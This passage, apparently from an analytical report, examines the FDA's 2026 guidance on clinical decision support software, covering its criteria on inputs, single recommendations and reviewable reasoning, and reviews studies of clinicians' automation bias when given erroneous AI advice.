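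The FDA's treatment of step counts is harder to explain. In its example, software tracks the average number of steps per day for a patient with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition, and suggests follow-up such as a breathing test or a chest scan. A sensor presumably counts the steps, and the software compares the averages over time. Yet the FDA treats these averages as medical information and hourly oxygen and heart rate readings as a pattern. Perhaps a daily average is coarse enough to count as a separate measurement each day. Or perhaps a step counter is not a sensor system in the required sense, because a sensor system measures something for a medical purpose and the FDA does not regard every activity monitor as medical. The second explanation is awkward because the software uses the steps to judge whether a disease is getting worse.

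Troponin is the most difficult example. Damaged heart muscle releases this protein into the blood, and each troponin test produces an ordinary laboratory result, but the FDA says that software analysing a series of troponin readings over 24 hours to estimate the size of a heart attack is analysing a pattern. In another example, software uses "cardiac enzyme laboratory results" and written ECG findings to identify a possible heart attack, and the FDA does not say that this software fails Criterion 1. The FDA also accepts software that interprets daily results of a basic metabolic panel, a common set of blood tests, and suggests intravenous fluids for a hospital patient. Repeated laboratory results can therefore form a pattern, but they do not always do so.

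The examples with a stated frequency look like this in order:

| Input | Timing | Result under Criterion 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals between heartbeats | Five in succession | Fails: pattern |
| Continuous glucose monitor output | Every 30 minutes | Fails: pattern |
| Oxygen level and heart rate | Hourly | Fails: pattern |
| Troponin | Series over 24 hours | Fails: pattern |
| Heart rate, oxygen level and blood pressure in heart failure | Daily | Passes, since the FDA names no failure |
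| Basic metabolic panel | Daily | Passes |
| Steps walked | Daily average | Passes |

### Vital signs every four hours

The FDA concedes that there is "a continuum between a single sample and a continuous sample" and refers readers to its examples. FDA Law Blog points out that this sentence was already in the 2022 guidance and regards the new wording on patterns as more a clarification than a real change. Danielle Faruq, a digital health specialist at the FDA, said much the same at the agency's town hall. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), a briefing from another law firm, finds no "fundamental deregulatory shift" in the guidance as a whole.

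Nurses on a hospital ward might record heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen level every four hours. That is more often than the daily readings that pass and much less often than the hourly readings that fail. The FDA gives no numerical cutoff that would settle the case.

These readings could reasonably be called a pattern, because they are repeated sensor measurements taken in a regular sequence. Nurses may also take at least as many readings in a day as the troponin series contains. But a nurse's visit to the bedside looks a lot like a discrete clinical encounter, and the readings are intermittent in the ordinary sense of the word. The FDA leaves room for both views by saying only that such measurements "generally" are not a pattern "by themselves".

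How the software uses the readings probably matters. A program that calculates a score from only the latest set is arguably using point-in-time measurements, whereas one that looks for a downward trend across the last six sets depends on the sequence. This distinction would explain the troponin example, since only a series can show how the level rises and falls. It explains the heart failure example less well, because a program that predicts hospital admission from daily readings would presumably look for changes from one day to the next, yet it still meets Criterion 1.

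Nurses often check patients more frequently as they get sicker, so a program designed for four-hourly readings may receive hourly ones for the sickest patients. The criterion depends on what the maker intends the software to analyse. If the maker knows that hospitals will enter hourly readings and designs the software to accept them, the maker would struggle to argue that the software is intended only for four-hourly ones.

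For now, the safest course for such a maker is to ask the agency. Deoras told companies that they could request a formal determination of whether a product is a device, under section 513(g) of the Act, or discuss the criteria with staff through the agency's early feedback process. A favourable answer on four-hourly readings would settle only the question of input. The heart failure program uses daily readings and is still a device because it fails Criteria 3 and 4, and an alarm for deteriorating patients would face the same problem. AGG is therefore too generous in writing that software relying solely on discrete measurements generally qualifies as non-device decision support.

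### Displaying data without interpreting them

Software that only displays or passes on data such as a patient's oxygen trace doesn't need the decision support exemption. Congress removed it from the definition of a device through other parts of section 520(o), and the FDA says in a footnote that it does not consider such software decision support. On a literal reading, a screen at the nurses' station that shows the trace would fail Criterion 1, which includes the word "acquire", because the software behind the screen acquires a signal.

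Software that faithfully copies a monitor's readings is treated differently because it adds no judgement about the patient. If the trace shows an oxygen level of 88%, the nurse still has to decide what that means. A frozen or delayed display could cause harm, but the nurse is relying only on the monitor's measurement and her own interpretation.

The ECG shows how narrow this category is. Software that generates a waveform from the leads' electrical signals is a device, even if it does nothing else, because it produces the measurement. Software that only displays the finished waveform on another screen can fall outside device law. If that software also detects arrhythmias in the waveform, the detection feature is a device function.

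Simple flags are harder to classify. The FDA accepts software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug that is more dangerous when potassium is low. Because this software does more than display a number, it has to qualify as decision support, and it can because the potassium level is medical information. A program that turned a continuous oxygen trace red below 90% would assess the clinical significance of a signal. It would probably lose the protection for display software and also fail Criterion 1, even though it makes an equally simple comparison with a threshold.

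### Whether input is a good test

The FDA's guidance defends Criterion 1 only briefly, saying that products that interpret images, signals and patterns "have been regulated as devices for many years". That is true, and the agency's reviewers were asking for performance statistics on ECG software in the 1990s. This history may explain why Congress left the products' status unchanged in 2016, but it doesn't show that regulating them as devices was sensible.

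A better argument is that other tools depend on the finding. A doctor can judge whether a potassium level of 4.0 fits the patient in front of her, but not whether the laboratory instrument converted an electrical response into the right number. If device law didn't cover the software that does this conversion, its errors would carry over into every later program that used the potassium level. Each program could show its reasoning perfectly and still start from a false number. Criterion 1 keeps the conversion under regulation and lets later programs use the result.

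It is also fairly easy to establish what data a tool reads. A company knows this long before it knows how well the software performs, so it can plan its evidence and budget early. This advantage disappears when data is sampled repeatedly but not continuously, as much hospital data is.

Input type is a poor measure of risk. A program that recommends a follow-up test after finding an irregularity in five heartbeat intervals fails Criterion 1. A program that suggests intravenous fluids from daily blood tests passes, and if it also meets Criterion 4, it is not a device. Nothing about the two kinds of data suggests that the heart program needs more scrutiny. A needless follow-up test takes some time and money, although a missed irregularity could be serious. The wrong fluid can harm a hospital patient within hours.

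The type of input also doesn't reliably show whether a clinician can check the software. Anyone with an ECG printout and a ruler can measure five intervals. A large neural network could use only permitted inputs, such as several hundred entries from a medical record, and still combine them in a way that nobody can retrace. Criterion 4 deals with that problem directly. Criterion 1 can impose device regulation on a simple calculation from a signal even when the clinician can check all of it.

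The test may also encourage worse software. Even if hourly readings predict deterioration better than a daily average, a company has a reason to use the average, because doing so may let it avoid the cost of being a device manufacturer. Patients would then get a less accurate tool with less outside scrutiny.

On balance, Criterion 1 is a reasonable way to identify software that does the work of a measuring or imaging instrument, but it doesn't reliably pick out dangerous software. That fault would be much more serious if every device faced the same requirements, but the FDA takes risk into account later, when it assigns the device to a class.

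### Heart software in class II

The FDA's classification of cardiovascular machine learning-based notification software is an example of that later step. The FDA defines this type as software that uses machine learning to suggest how likely a patient is to have a cardiovascular condition. The software looks for a single condition in one or more non-invasive physiological inputs obtained during routine care. Its output is a reason for referral or further testing but is not of diagnostic quality. The definition excludes software intended to detect arrhythmias.

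The first product of this type was Viz HCM, made by Viz.ai. It analyses ECGs for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an abnormal thickening of the heart muscle. The FDA received the company's De Novo request on 10 January 2023. According to Blankenship, the classification has applied since 3 August 2023, although the Federal Register order that formally established it took effect only on 11 September 2026. *CDRH New* (2026), the FDA device centre's list of announcements, includes the order under 10 September.

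A program that analyses an ECG waveform does not qualify for the enforcement discretion that the FDA intends to exercise for the cardiovascular risk program, even though their outputs are similar. Both give a clinician one estimate to consider, and neither is meant to settle the diagnosis. The FDA offers this discretion only to software that meets every criterion except Criterion 3, and the ECG program fails Criterion 1 because it analyses a waveform. Showing the clinician how it reached its estimate would not make it eligible.

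Although the software failed Criterion 1, the FDA placed it in class II, with special controls, rather than in the strictest class. A similar product has since gone through the 510(k) route. Anumana's algorithm analyses a standard 12-lead ECG for cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart. The FDA (2026) received the submission on 28 November 2025 and found the algorithm substantially equivalent to an existing device on 7 April 2026, a little over four months later. The De Novo decision on Viz HCM had taken almost seven months, but two cases are too few to show how much time the 510(k) route usually saves.

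Software that analyses images can fall into the same class. In June 2026 the FDA (2026) issued an order assigning class II to a type of machine-learning software that takes measurements from radiological images. This type includes a predetermined change control plan for later updates.

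## Advice or directive: what a tool tells the clinician

Software that uses only medical information can still be a device because of its output or its audience. Criterion 3 covers both, since it requires the software to support or give recommendations to a health care professional. The FDA interprets this to mean that the software must not "replace or direct" the professional's judgement, though Congress did not use those verbs in the criterion.

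### Lists and single answers

In the FDA's reading, software meets Criterion 3 if it offers information and options that professionals can weigh with everything else they know about the patient, but not if it gives a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment "output or directive". The FDA accepts a list of options, a ranked list, or a list of possible next steps. A program can therefore meet the criterion if it ranks treatments for a patient with glaucoma, but not if it names only the top one.

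The list of options a tool offers can be short. When a participant at an FDA webinar in October 2022 asked how many options were enough, Jessica Paulsen, a division director, replied that the agency did not specify a number and that "a couple" might do. She thought that advice to do nothing, given alone, sounded like a single directive. The options can also be of different types. Another participant described a tool that suggested medication, procedures and bracing for nerve pain from the lower back, and a colleague of Paulsen's said it seemed to be on the right track.

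The FDA explained the rule in its 2022 guidance, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces. The agency was worried about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. It thought a doctor who sees one answer is more likely to accept it, and less likely to look for other information, than a doctor who chooses from a list.

Yet the FDA accepts several outputs that contain a single message. Software may warn that a patient with asthma should not receive a non-selective beta blocker, advise a doctor to cancel a duplicate test, or remind her that a patient is due for breast screening. Advice to cancel a test is highly directive. The FDA accepts such outputs partly because these product types come from the 2014 federal report on health information technology, which treated most decision support leniently. Most of them also apply a rule that the doctor could look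 up, such as a warning on a drug label. The FDA seems more concerned about software that works out an answer for a particular patient.

### Risk scores and the 2022 guidance

The 2022 guidance also treated a risk score or probability for a specific disease, or a statement that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease, as a specific output. These outputs therefore failed Criterion 3.

A risk score is specific, but it gives little direction on treatment. If a program estimates that a patient has a 12% chance of a heart attack in the next ten years, one doctor might prescribe a statin and another might first suggest exercise and a better diet. Automation bias remains a concern because a doctor could trust the 12% too readily, but she still has to decide how to treat the patient.

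The rule could also discourage developers from showing useful information. The FDA accepted, and still accepts, a program that recommends that a doctor consider more frequent mammograms or an additional ultrasound, based on family history, earlier mammogram results and the status of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. Such a program presumably has to judge that the patient's risk is higher than usual. Under the 2022 guidance, showing that risk as a percentage would have made the program fail Criterion 3, even though the percentage would help the doctor decide whether the extra scans were worthwhile.

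Some institutions applied the rule broadly. *Clinical Decision Support Tool FDA Requirements* (Eto, 2022), a checklist for research projects, directed any tool that produced a single output or a risk score to FDA requirements.

At the webinar, Sophia Bessias of Duke Health asked about the Wells score, which estimates the likelihood of a blood clot in the lung, and a standard score for long-term cardiovascular risk. Paulsen pointed her to the FDA's separate guidance on device software and mobile apps. Under it, the FDA exercises enforcement discretion over simple calculations that clinicians routinely use, which might include a risk score from a clinical guideline. The 2022 rule was therefore a bigger problem for new scores, especially complex machine-learning ones, than for formulas that doctors already knew.

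There was no similar solution for software that recommended a treatment when only one made sense. The law firm Frier Levitt reports the common criticism that the rule made developers offer an artificial choice even when clinical guidelines supported a single best treatment. Covington attributes the rule partly to the statute's use of the plural "recommendations", to which the FDA appeared to give significant weight. The agency nevertheless repeated its preference for options over a single recommendation in a December 2024 list of questions and answers, according to Medmarc's *FDA Stands Its Ground on CDS Guidance*.

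### The January 2026 policy

In January 2026 the FDA kept its view that a specific output fails Criterion 3, but added enforcement discretion for cases where only one option is clinically appropriate. It also deleted its statement about risk scores. At the FDA town hall in March, Aneesh Deoras confirmed that a tool giving a single risk score could qualify for enforcement discretion, but not for the exemption.

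The FDA moved its discussion of automation bias to Criterion 4 and dropped the claim that a single answer makes the bias worse. Software that gives a single answer still fails Criterion 3, but the FDA no longer explains why in the guidance. FDA Law Blog said it was unclear why the FDA had chosen enforcement discretion instead of broadening its interpretation of the criterion.

The FDA illustrates the policy with seven tools and describes changes to each that would bring it back under active oversight.

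The long-term cardiovascular risk tool qualifies for discretion, but the version that predicts an event in the next 24 hours does not. Deoras said the 24-hour version fails Criterion 4 because the clinician would not have enough time to consider the basis for the prediction. He added that some software predicting harm within 24 hours could still meet that criterion. FDA Law Blog points out that the acceptable prediction period is unclear, and Deoras's answer suggests there may be no fixed period.

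A program may recommend one FDA-approved antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. A program that also analyses spectroscopy data, which record how a sample interacts with light, to diagnose a bacterial infection fails Criterion 1 because it interprets a raw measurement, even if it recommends the same drug.

The FDA exercises enforcement discretion over a tool that estimates the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. Doctors and patients use the estimates to plan before surgery. But the agency would oversee a tool that uses near real-time measurements to predict death during the operation or hospital stay, so that staff can escalate care immediately.

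These two tools differ in their data, prediction period and purpose, so the example doesn't show which difference matters. Deoras did not discuss it at the town hall. The near real-time measurements probably fail Criterion 1, and the need for immediate action probably fails Criterion 4. A tool that predicted death in hospital from records available weeks before surgery would have neither problem and could probably qualify for discretion.

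Software may assign a patient with chronic low back pain to a single course of care, such as conservative management or referral to a spine surgeon, without FDA oversight. The FDA would oversee similar software for acute pain caused by trauma or another emergency. Deoras said the acute-pain software fails Criterion 4. The output could be the same in both cases, but the patient with chronic pain can usually wait while the doctor reads the guideline.

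The remaining examples are a treatment plan for cognitive impairment, a draft summary of a radiologist's findings, and a differential diagnosis, which is a set of possible explanations for a patient's symptoms. The treatment plan is a clear change from 2022, when the FDA listed treatment plans for individual patients among the outputs that failed Criterion 3. The agency now exercises discretion over the plan in this example if a professional reviews, revises and finalises it, but not if the software also analyses brain scans.

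The FDA gives ten altered versions in all, and none of them loses enforcement discretion because a second option was also appropriate. Most lose it because of their data or because the decision is urgent. The examples help explain the other criteria, but they don't show developers where the new condition stops applying.

One product can avoid device status altogether instead of relying on enforcement discretion. In 2022 the FDA classed software as a device if it named a specific chemotherapy drug based on the patient's diagnosis and a biopsy result confirmed by a pathologist. In 2026 it accepted software that uses the same kinds of information to identify a patient as belonging to the population for which a particular chemotherapy drug is approved. The second program meets Criterion 3 and is not a device if it also meets Criterion 4. In practice the doctor may learn much the same thing from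 both, but the second program reports that the patient matches the drug's label without recommending the drug as the best choice.

### Whether a second option helps

Suppose a patient has an infection and, because of allergies and resistant bacteria, only one antibiotic is suitable. A developer trying to satisfy the 2022 guidance could have made the software also list a second drug that the bacteria resist. Listing it would not have helped the patient, and the doctor might have picked it by mistake.

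A second option is more useful if a reasonable doctor might choose it. For example, if two antibiotics would work but one could damage the patient's kidneys, seeing both might remind the doctor to check kidney function. The FDA's original argument is strongest in cases like this. But that argument depends on the quality of the alternatives, and the agency's test is mostly about the format of the output.

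A ranked list can also influence a doctor almost as strongly as a single answer. If software gives one diagnosis a probability of 97% and divides the remaining 3% between two others, most doctors will concentrate on the first. The list shows them what else the software considered, but it is unlikely to remove automation bias.

A scale would describe these differences better than a pass-or-fail test. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on such a scale for medical devices that use generative AI. One axis runs from non-directive information, through information that directs action, to fully autonomous action, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The other measures the potential harm from an incorrect output, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*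 (2026). The discussion paper proposes no policy change. A scale could help the FDA decide how closely to regulate a device, but Criterion 3 of the exemption is still pass or fail.

### Who decides that only one option is appropriate

The FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) notes that the guidance also does not explain how the agency will judge whether a recommendation is the only appropriate one. In practice the developer decides this first, just as it first decides whether its software is exempt, and the agency might disagree later, perhaps after a complaint.

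The condition has at least two plausible meanings. It could mean strictly that every other option would be medically wrong for the patient, or more loosely that it is reasonable for this kind of software to give one answer. The wording of the guidance, "only one option is clinically appropriate", favours the strict reading, but the examples favour the looser one. Several antibiotics can often treat the same infection, and doctors can reasonably disagree about when to refer a patient with chronic back pain to a surgeon. A risk score isn't an option, yet Deoras said discretion applies where "providing a single risk score is clinically appropriate".

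The differential diagnosis example comes closest to a usable standard. The software may show several diagnoses, or just one if the alternatives are "highly improbable". This condition can be circular for a machine-learning model, because the model itself may be estimating how probable the alternatives are. If its estimate is wrong, the software didn't meet the condition for discretion, but because of the discretion nobody at the FDA has tested whether the model is usually right.

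The strict reading also fits poorly with US law, which classifies software by function rather than by individual output. A program that always names a single antibiotic would satisfy the strict condition for a patient who can take only that drug, but not for a patient who could take any of three.

A developer could show every acceptable option and give a single answer only when one remains, which is roughly how the differential diagnosis tool works. But Deoras said that this tool fails Criterion 3 and relies on discretion, even though it sometimes shows several diagnoses. Apparently, the possibility of a single answer takes the whole function outside the exemption.

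For now, a developer's best evidence is probably a current guideline that recommends one option for a clearly defined group of patients. If respected guidelines disagree, showing the alternatives would be safer.

### What a developer gains and risks

A developer that qualifies for enforcement discretion can sell its software without premarket review and give doctors a direct answer without padding it. Patients may benefit from simpler advice, but they lose an outside check on its accuracy. FDA Law Blog, which considers the agency's past oversight of low-risk software too conservative at times, still warns that risk scores and likely diagnoses could endanger patients if developers haven't properly validated them.

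Enforcement discretion also gives companies less legal security than the exemption. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) warns that the discretion may not last from one administration to the next. The FDA introduced this policy without first asking for public comment and could presumably narrow it just as quickly, without any change in the law.

The agency has dropped a similar idea before. In a 2019 draft, it planned to exercise enforcement discretion over some software for non-serious conditions, such as a tool that suggests possible allergens. Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* points out that the final 2022 guidance did not mention that policy. This is only a partial precedent, because the 2019 policy was a proposal that companies had less reason to rely on. At the 2022 webinar, FDA officials stressed that they were keeping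 the enforcement policies they had already finalized, including the one for simple calculators.

If the FDA withdrew the 2026 policy, a developer might have to redesign its software, seek authorisation or stop selling the function, and it could not count on a transition period. At the webinar, someone asked about a grace period for products already on sale that now appeared to be devices. Brendan O'Leary, then acting director of the FDA's digital health centre, replied that the guidance had not turned any non-device into a device. He offered no grace period and encouraged developers to talk to the agency. The FDA could make the same argument more easily about software under discretion, since it has said from the start that this software is a device.

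In *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff advises companies to keep device-like documentation and controls. This is sensible because a company would struggle to reconstruct years of design decisions and test results for a later submission. But a company that follows the advice pays for much of the work of a device manufacturer and still cannot tell hospitals that the FDA has reviewed its product.

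Under the 2026 policy, developers no longer have to add a second option to avoid FDA enforcement. Some still have a legal reason to do so, and a developer that wants more legal security can offer a list of options and try to meet all four criteria.

### The same advice for patients

Criterion 3 requires the recommendations to go to a health care professional, which the FDA defines as someone licensed, registered or certified by a state or other governing body to provide health care. This includes nurses, pharmacists, clinical social workers and technologists as well as doctors, but not patients or family caregivers.

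A program that gives a doctor a list of asthma treatments and explains its reasoning can fall outside device law, but it is a device if its maker intends the same list for patients. Another FDA example is software that calculates an insulin dose for a person with diabetes from food, blood glucose and planned exercise. It fails Criterion 3 because its user is not a health professional, and Criterion 4 because the decision is urgent. Deoras said that even under medical oversight, software in an ultrasound device used by a patient would fail Criterion 3 if it made recommendations to the patient.

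The distinction exists because the exemption relies on the user to catch mistakes. A doctor who sees an unsuitable asthma drug on the list may recognise the mistake, but a patient may not know there is anything to question. Applied Clinical Trials reports that the FDA's 2026 discussion paper similarly suggests that generative AI for patients may need stricter controls, because limited expertise can make errors harder to recognise.

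Professional status is only a rough guide to expertise. A dentist is a health care professional under the FDA's definition but may know less about a rare lung disease than a patient who has lived with it for twenty years. The patient may also have more time to read the evidence. However, a developer cannot test the knowledge of everyone who downloads an app, and a licence is much easier to verify.

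The FDA's new enforcement discretion for single recommendations doesn't solve this problem, because even if software for patients no longer has to offer several options, it still isn't intended for clinicians. Covington notes that the FDA's earlier drafts proposed discretion for some patient decision support, but that neither the 2022 nor the 2026 guidance included it.

Other FDA policies cover some of these products and may also apply to certain chatbots. Paulsen explained that the agency exercises discretion over software that helps patients manage their condition without giving specific treatment suggestions. An asthma app that helps a patient track symptoms could fall under that policy, but not if it told the patient which inhaler to use.

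## Whether a clinician can check the reasoning

Under Criterion 4, a health care professional must be able to independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. A program that uses only permitted data and offers a doctor a sensible list of options can still be a device if the doctor can't find out how it arrived at them. This is often the hardest criterion for machine-learning software to meet, because nobody may be able to explain the basis for a model's recommendation in terms a doctor would recognise.

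### What the FDA asks makers to disclose

In its 2026 guidance, the FDA recommends that makers supply four kinds of information, in the software or its labelling:

- what the software is for, which professionals should use it, and for which patients;
- which medical information it needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and what quality the data must have;
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the algorithm, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical validation studies;
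- relevant facts about the individual patient, including what the software does not know, such as a missing or corrupted test result.

The account of the algorithm takes the most work. The description of the data should let a doctor judge whether the patients in it resemble her own and whether the developer followed good practice, such as testing the algorithm on different cases from those it learned from. The validation results should identify any patient groups for whom performance is untested or varies widely. A doctor in a rural clinic could then notice, for example, that every case came from large teaching hospitals.

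The FDA also wants the doctor to be able to see how the software applied its logic to her patient, for example by matching the patient's details to the criteria in a guideline. She must be able to access and understand the sources, but they need not be public. Information the developer gives to users can be enough. To avoid overloading the doctor, the developer should put the most relevant information first and make further detail available. Some developers may need usability tests to check whether their approach works.

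For urgent decisions, the FDA considers that no amount of disclosure will do, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to use it.

The January 2026 revision changed the reasoning behind Criterion 4 more than its practical demands. The FDA previously discussed automation bias under Criterion 3 but now uses it to support its reading of Criterion 4. It also now considers both the level of automation and the urgency of the decision when it judges whether a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation. Automation bias fits better under Criterion 4 because it affects whether people check an answer, whatever its format.

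Automation bias can lead a doctor to follow bad advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the software did not prompt her (an error of omission). A list of reasons can help her catch bad advice, but it does little to prevent errors of omission, because the screen may show nothing to review.

The law firm Cooley objects in its briefing *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that the FDA still supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 paper from an aerospace institute, published before smartphones were widely used. This is a fair criticism of the citation, but a weaker one of the concern itself, because researchers have since tested clinicians directly.

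### The kidney program and the mammography program

The FDA illustrates Criterion 4 with a program for patients with end-stage kidney disease. The program uses the patient's diagnosis, laboratory results and demographic details to list treatment options from practice guidelines. The decision is not urgent, and the FDA expects the doctor to have the time and training to understand the guidelines.

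The program lists its inputs and the data quality it needs. It describes its method in plain language and names the guidelines, which contain enough information about how they were developed and about the underlying studies. For each patient, it shows how the facts match the guideline's criteria and whether any expected information was missing. This program meets Criterion 4, and is not a device if it also meets the other three criteria.

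If the software lists a transplant as an option, the doctor can compare the guideline's conditions for a transplant with the patient's record and notice whether the software has used an out-of-date test result. She doesn't need to know anything about programming to do this.

Another program in the guidance lists follow-up options after a patient's annual mammogram. It uses the medical record, including the findings in the latest mammography report, and does not analyse the image itself. The developer trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and reports summary performance based on how often later scans and biopsies found cancer. The labelling states the purpose, users, patient population and outputs clearly, and the doctor has enough time. The program is nevertheless a device, because the doctor does not have:

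- an adequate account of which information the software takes from the medical record and the radiologist's report;
- details of whether the development and validation datasets were independent, and of how the cases varied by site, breast density, ethnicity and other important factors;
- the key variables that influenced the recommendations.

The large dataset does not make up for these gaps. A doctor whose patients mostly have dense breasts can't tell whether the 100,000 cases include many women like them. And if the developer tested the algorithm on the cases used to train it, it could perform much worse in her clinic than reported.

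The kidney program's reasoning comes from a guideline that exists outside the software, so its maker only has to show which part applies. The mammography program's reasoning may exist only in the trained model, and better labelling alone could not give it an outside source. Its maker has to produce an explanation, and the doctor then has to decide whether to believe it.

Software can also meet this criterion without relying on a guideline. In another of the FDA's examples, software ranks chemotherapy drugs by analysing outcomes in a database of clinical studies. It identifies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study, explains how the developer selected the studies, and shows which ones best match the patient. An oncologist could review the same evidence and disagree with the ranking, for example because the best-matching study was small or had no comparison group.

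### Three meanings of "explanation"

An explanation of a machine-learning model can mean documents about the model, the factors behind a particular output, or a medical reason that the clinician could have worked out alone. A developer can provide any one of these without the other two.

Documents about the model describe its purpose, training data and test results. A doctor might read, for example, that the mammography program found 90% of later cancers in women over 50. This helps her decide how far to trust the program in general, but the document is the same for every patient, so she cannot learn from it why the program put an extra ultrasound at the top of the list for a particular patient.

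The factors behind an output are specific to the patient. The program might show that dense breast tissue and an earlier abnormal biopsy were the main reasons it ranked the ultrasound higher. The doctor can check that both facts are true and medically relevant, but she can't tell whether the program gave them the right weight.

A medical reason connects the facts to the recommendation through knowledge that the doctor has or can look up. For example, a guideline might recommend ultrasound for women with both features. A doctor who read that guideline could have made the same recommendation without the program.

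The statute refers to "the basis for such recommendations" and does not mention explanations. This wording suggests that general documents are not enough, because the basis for a recommendation includes whatever connects it to the patient. But the statute requires only that the clinician can "review" the basis, and people can review work they could not have produced themselves. The most natural reading is therefore that the clinician needs information about the particular recommendation that she can assess using her own knowledge.

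A list of the factors behind a recommendation sometimes lets a clinician check the reasoning. She can assess breast density if the list includes it, but she may not know what to make of the hour when someone ordered a blood test, even if the hour predicts illness because doctors order night-time tests for sicker patients. The FDA seems to take a similar view, since it asks for inputs whose meaning the intended user can understand independently.

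The FDA first proposed a much stricter test. Under its 2017 draft guidance, *Clinical and Patient Decision Support Software*, software could qualify for the exemption only if its user could reach the same advice unaided and the sources were publicly available. The FDA then believed that a practitioner could not independently evaluate a recommendation based on non-public information.

In one of the draft's examples, software could suggest raising the proportion of oxygen that a ventilator delivers by 0.1 if the oxygen pressure in the patient's blood was between 50 and 60 millimetres of mercury. A doctor with the guideline could easily work this out herself, but she could not reproduce the output of a model with thousands of learned weights. A company's private training data also would not have met the requirement for public sources.

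The 2017 test was clear and would have made Criterion 4 an effective safeguard, but it left little room for software that detects things a doctor would not. The 2026 guidance contains neither of that test's demands. It allows developers to supply the information and covers proprietary software. More machine-learning software can therefore qualify for the exemption, but the doctor's check is weaker because she may be reviewing the developer's description of the evidence instead of the evidence itself.

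### Whether a machine-learning model can pass

The FDA does not exclude machine learning from the exemption. It lists AI and machine-learning techniques, along with expert panels and meta-analyses, among the general approaches that a developer might describe to users. It recommends plain-language background information "regardless of the complexity of the software". The mammography program does not qualify for the exemption because information is missing, and the FDA does not say that a trained model could never supply it.

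But the FDA gives no clear example of a trained model that meets Criterion 4. The example programs that do meet it use guidelines, a database of studies, or a comparison between a lung patient's daily steps and those of similar people. Filling the three gaps in the mammography program would presumably be enough, but a developer would be inferring this from the fact that the FDA names no other failure.

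A small model can come close to the openness of a guideline. Suppose the mammography program used the following invented formula to decide how high to rank an ultrasound:

score = −5 + 0.8 (if the breasts are dense) + 1.1 (if an earlier biopsy was abnormal)

estimated chance of finding a cancer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

For a woman with dense breasts and no abnormal biopsy, the score is −4.2 and the estimate is about 1.5%. An abnormal biopsy adds 1.1, which raises the score to −3.1 and the estimate to about 4.3%. The program can display this calculation exactly. A doctor who thinks 1.1 is too much for a biopsy from twenty years ago can give it less weight.

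The weight a large neural network gives the biopsy varies with the case, and might depend on the patient's age, her medicines and several hundred other entries in the record. Software can estimate each input's effect by changing that input and measuring how much the output changes, but the resulting list simplifies the model's behaviour. Two methods can also produce different lists for the same patient, and the doctor has no way to choose between them.

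Factor lists also may not reveal mistakes in the training data. Drabiak (2022), in *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare*, gives the example of an X-ray tool whose developers used incorrect training data. Because the algorithm is opaque, the physician may not recognise the error, which becomes apparent only after prolonged use. Similarly, if some cancers were mislabelled as benign in the training data for a program that reads medical records, the program could list all the right variables and still give bad advice.

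A small model should therefore be able to meet Criterion 4 fairly easily. A large one could probably supply every item the FDA recommends, but it is less clear that a doctor could then usefully review the basis for its advice. Its developer has a stronger case if the model only finds the relevant guideline or studies and the doctor can judge the recommendation from those.

### Experiments with wrong advice

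Criterion 4 assumes that a clinician who can check the software won't rely mainly on its answer. Researchers have deliberately given clinicians bad advice to test whether they catch the mistakes.

In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues published *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised study in which 457 US hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Advice from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if they also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding the same kind of explanation reduced that drop to 9.1 points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

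The software in that study would fail Criterion 1 because it analysed images, but the study is still useful because it directly tested one of the three kinds of explanation. Showing clinicians the factors behind an output did not reliably help them reject bad outputs.

Wrong suggestions can mislead experienced specialists too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

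The second group's experience helped, but they still got more than half of these cases wrong. They could also do the task without the software, and they had the image in front of them. If being able to reach an answer on their own were enough to prevent overreliance, these readers should have done much better.

A trial in Pakistan tested whether training solves the problem for language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the trial ran from June to August 2025 and recruited physicians from several medical institutions. According to NEJM Clinician, a journal's summary service, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and they worked through six fictitious cases with the option of consulting ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions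 with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

The errors appeared in three of the six cases, according to Patel, who writes a newsletter on health care innovation. Physicians who received them averaged 73.3% diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% in the other group, and the accuracy of their top diagnosis was 18.3 percentage points lower. In the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, Akhtar (2025) planned to have reviewers who did not know each doctor's group do the scoring, using a rubric designed to detect uncritical acceptance of wrong information.

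If the accuracy figures cover all six cases, and the groups did equally well on the three with sound advice, the gap on the other three was about 23 points. That gap is between bad advice and good advice. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so part of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping the control group. Patel attributes the gap to "AI exposure", which is wrong because both groups had access to the AI.

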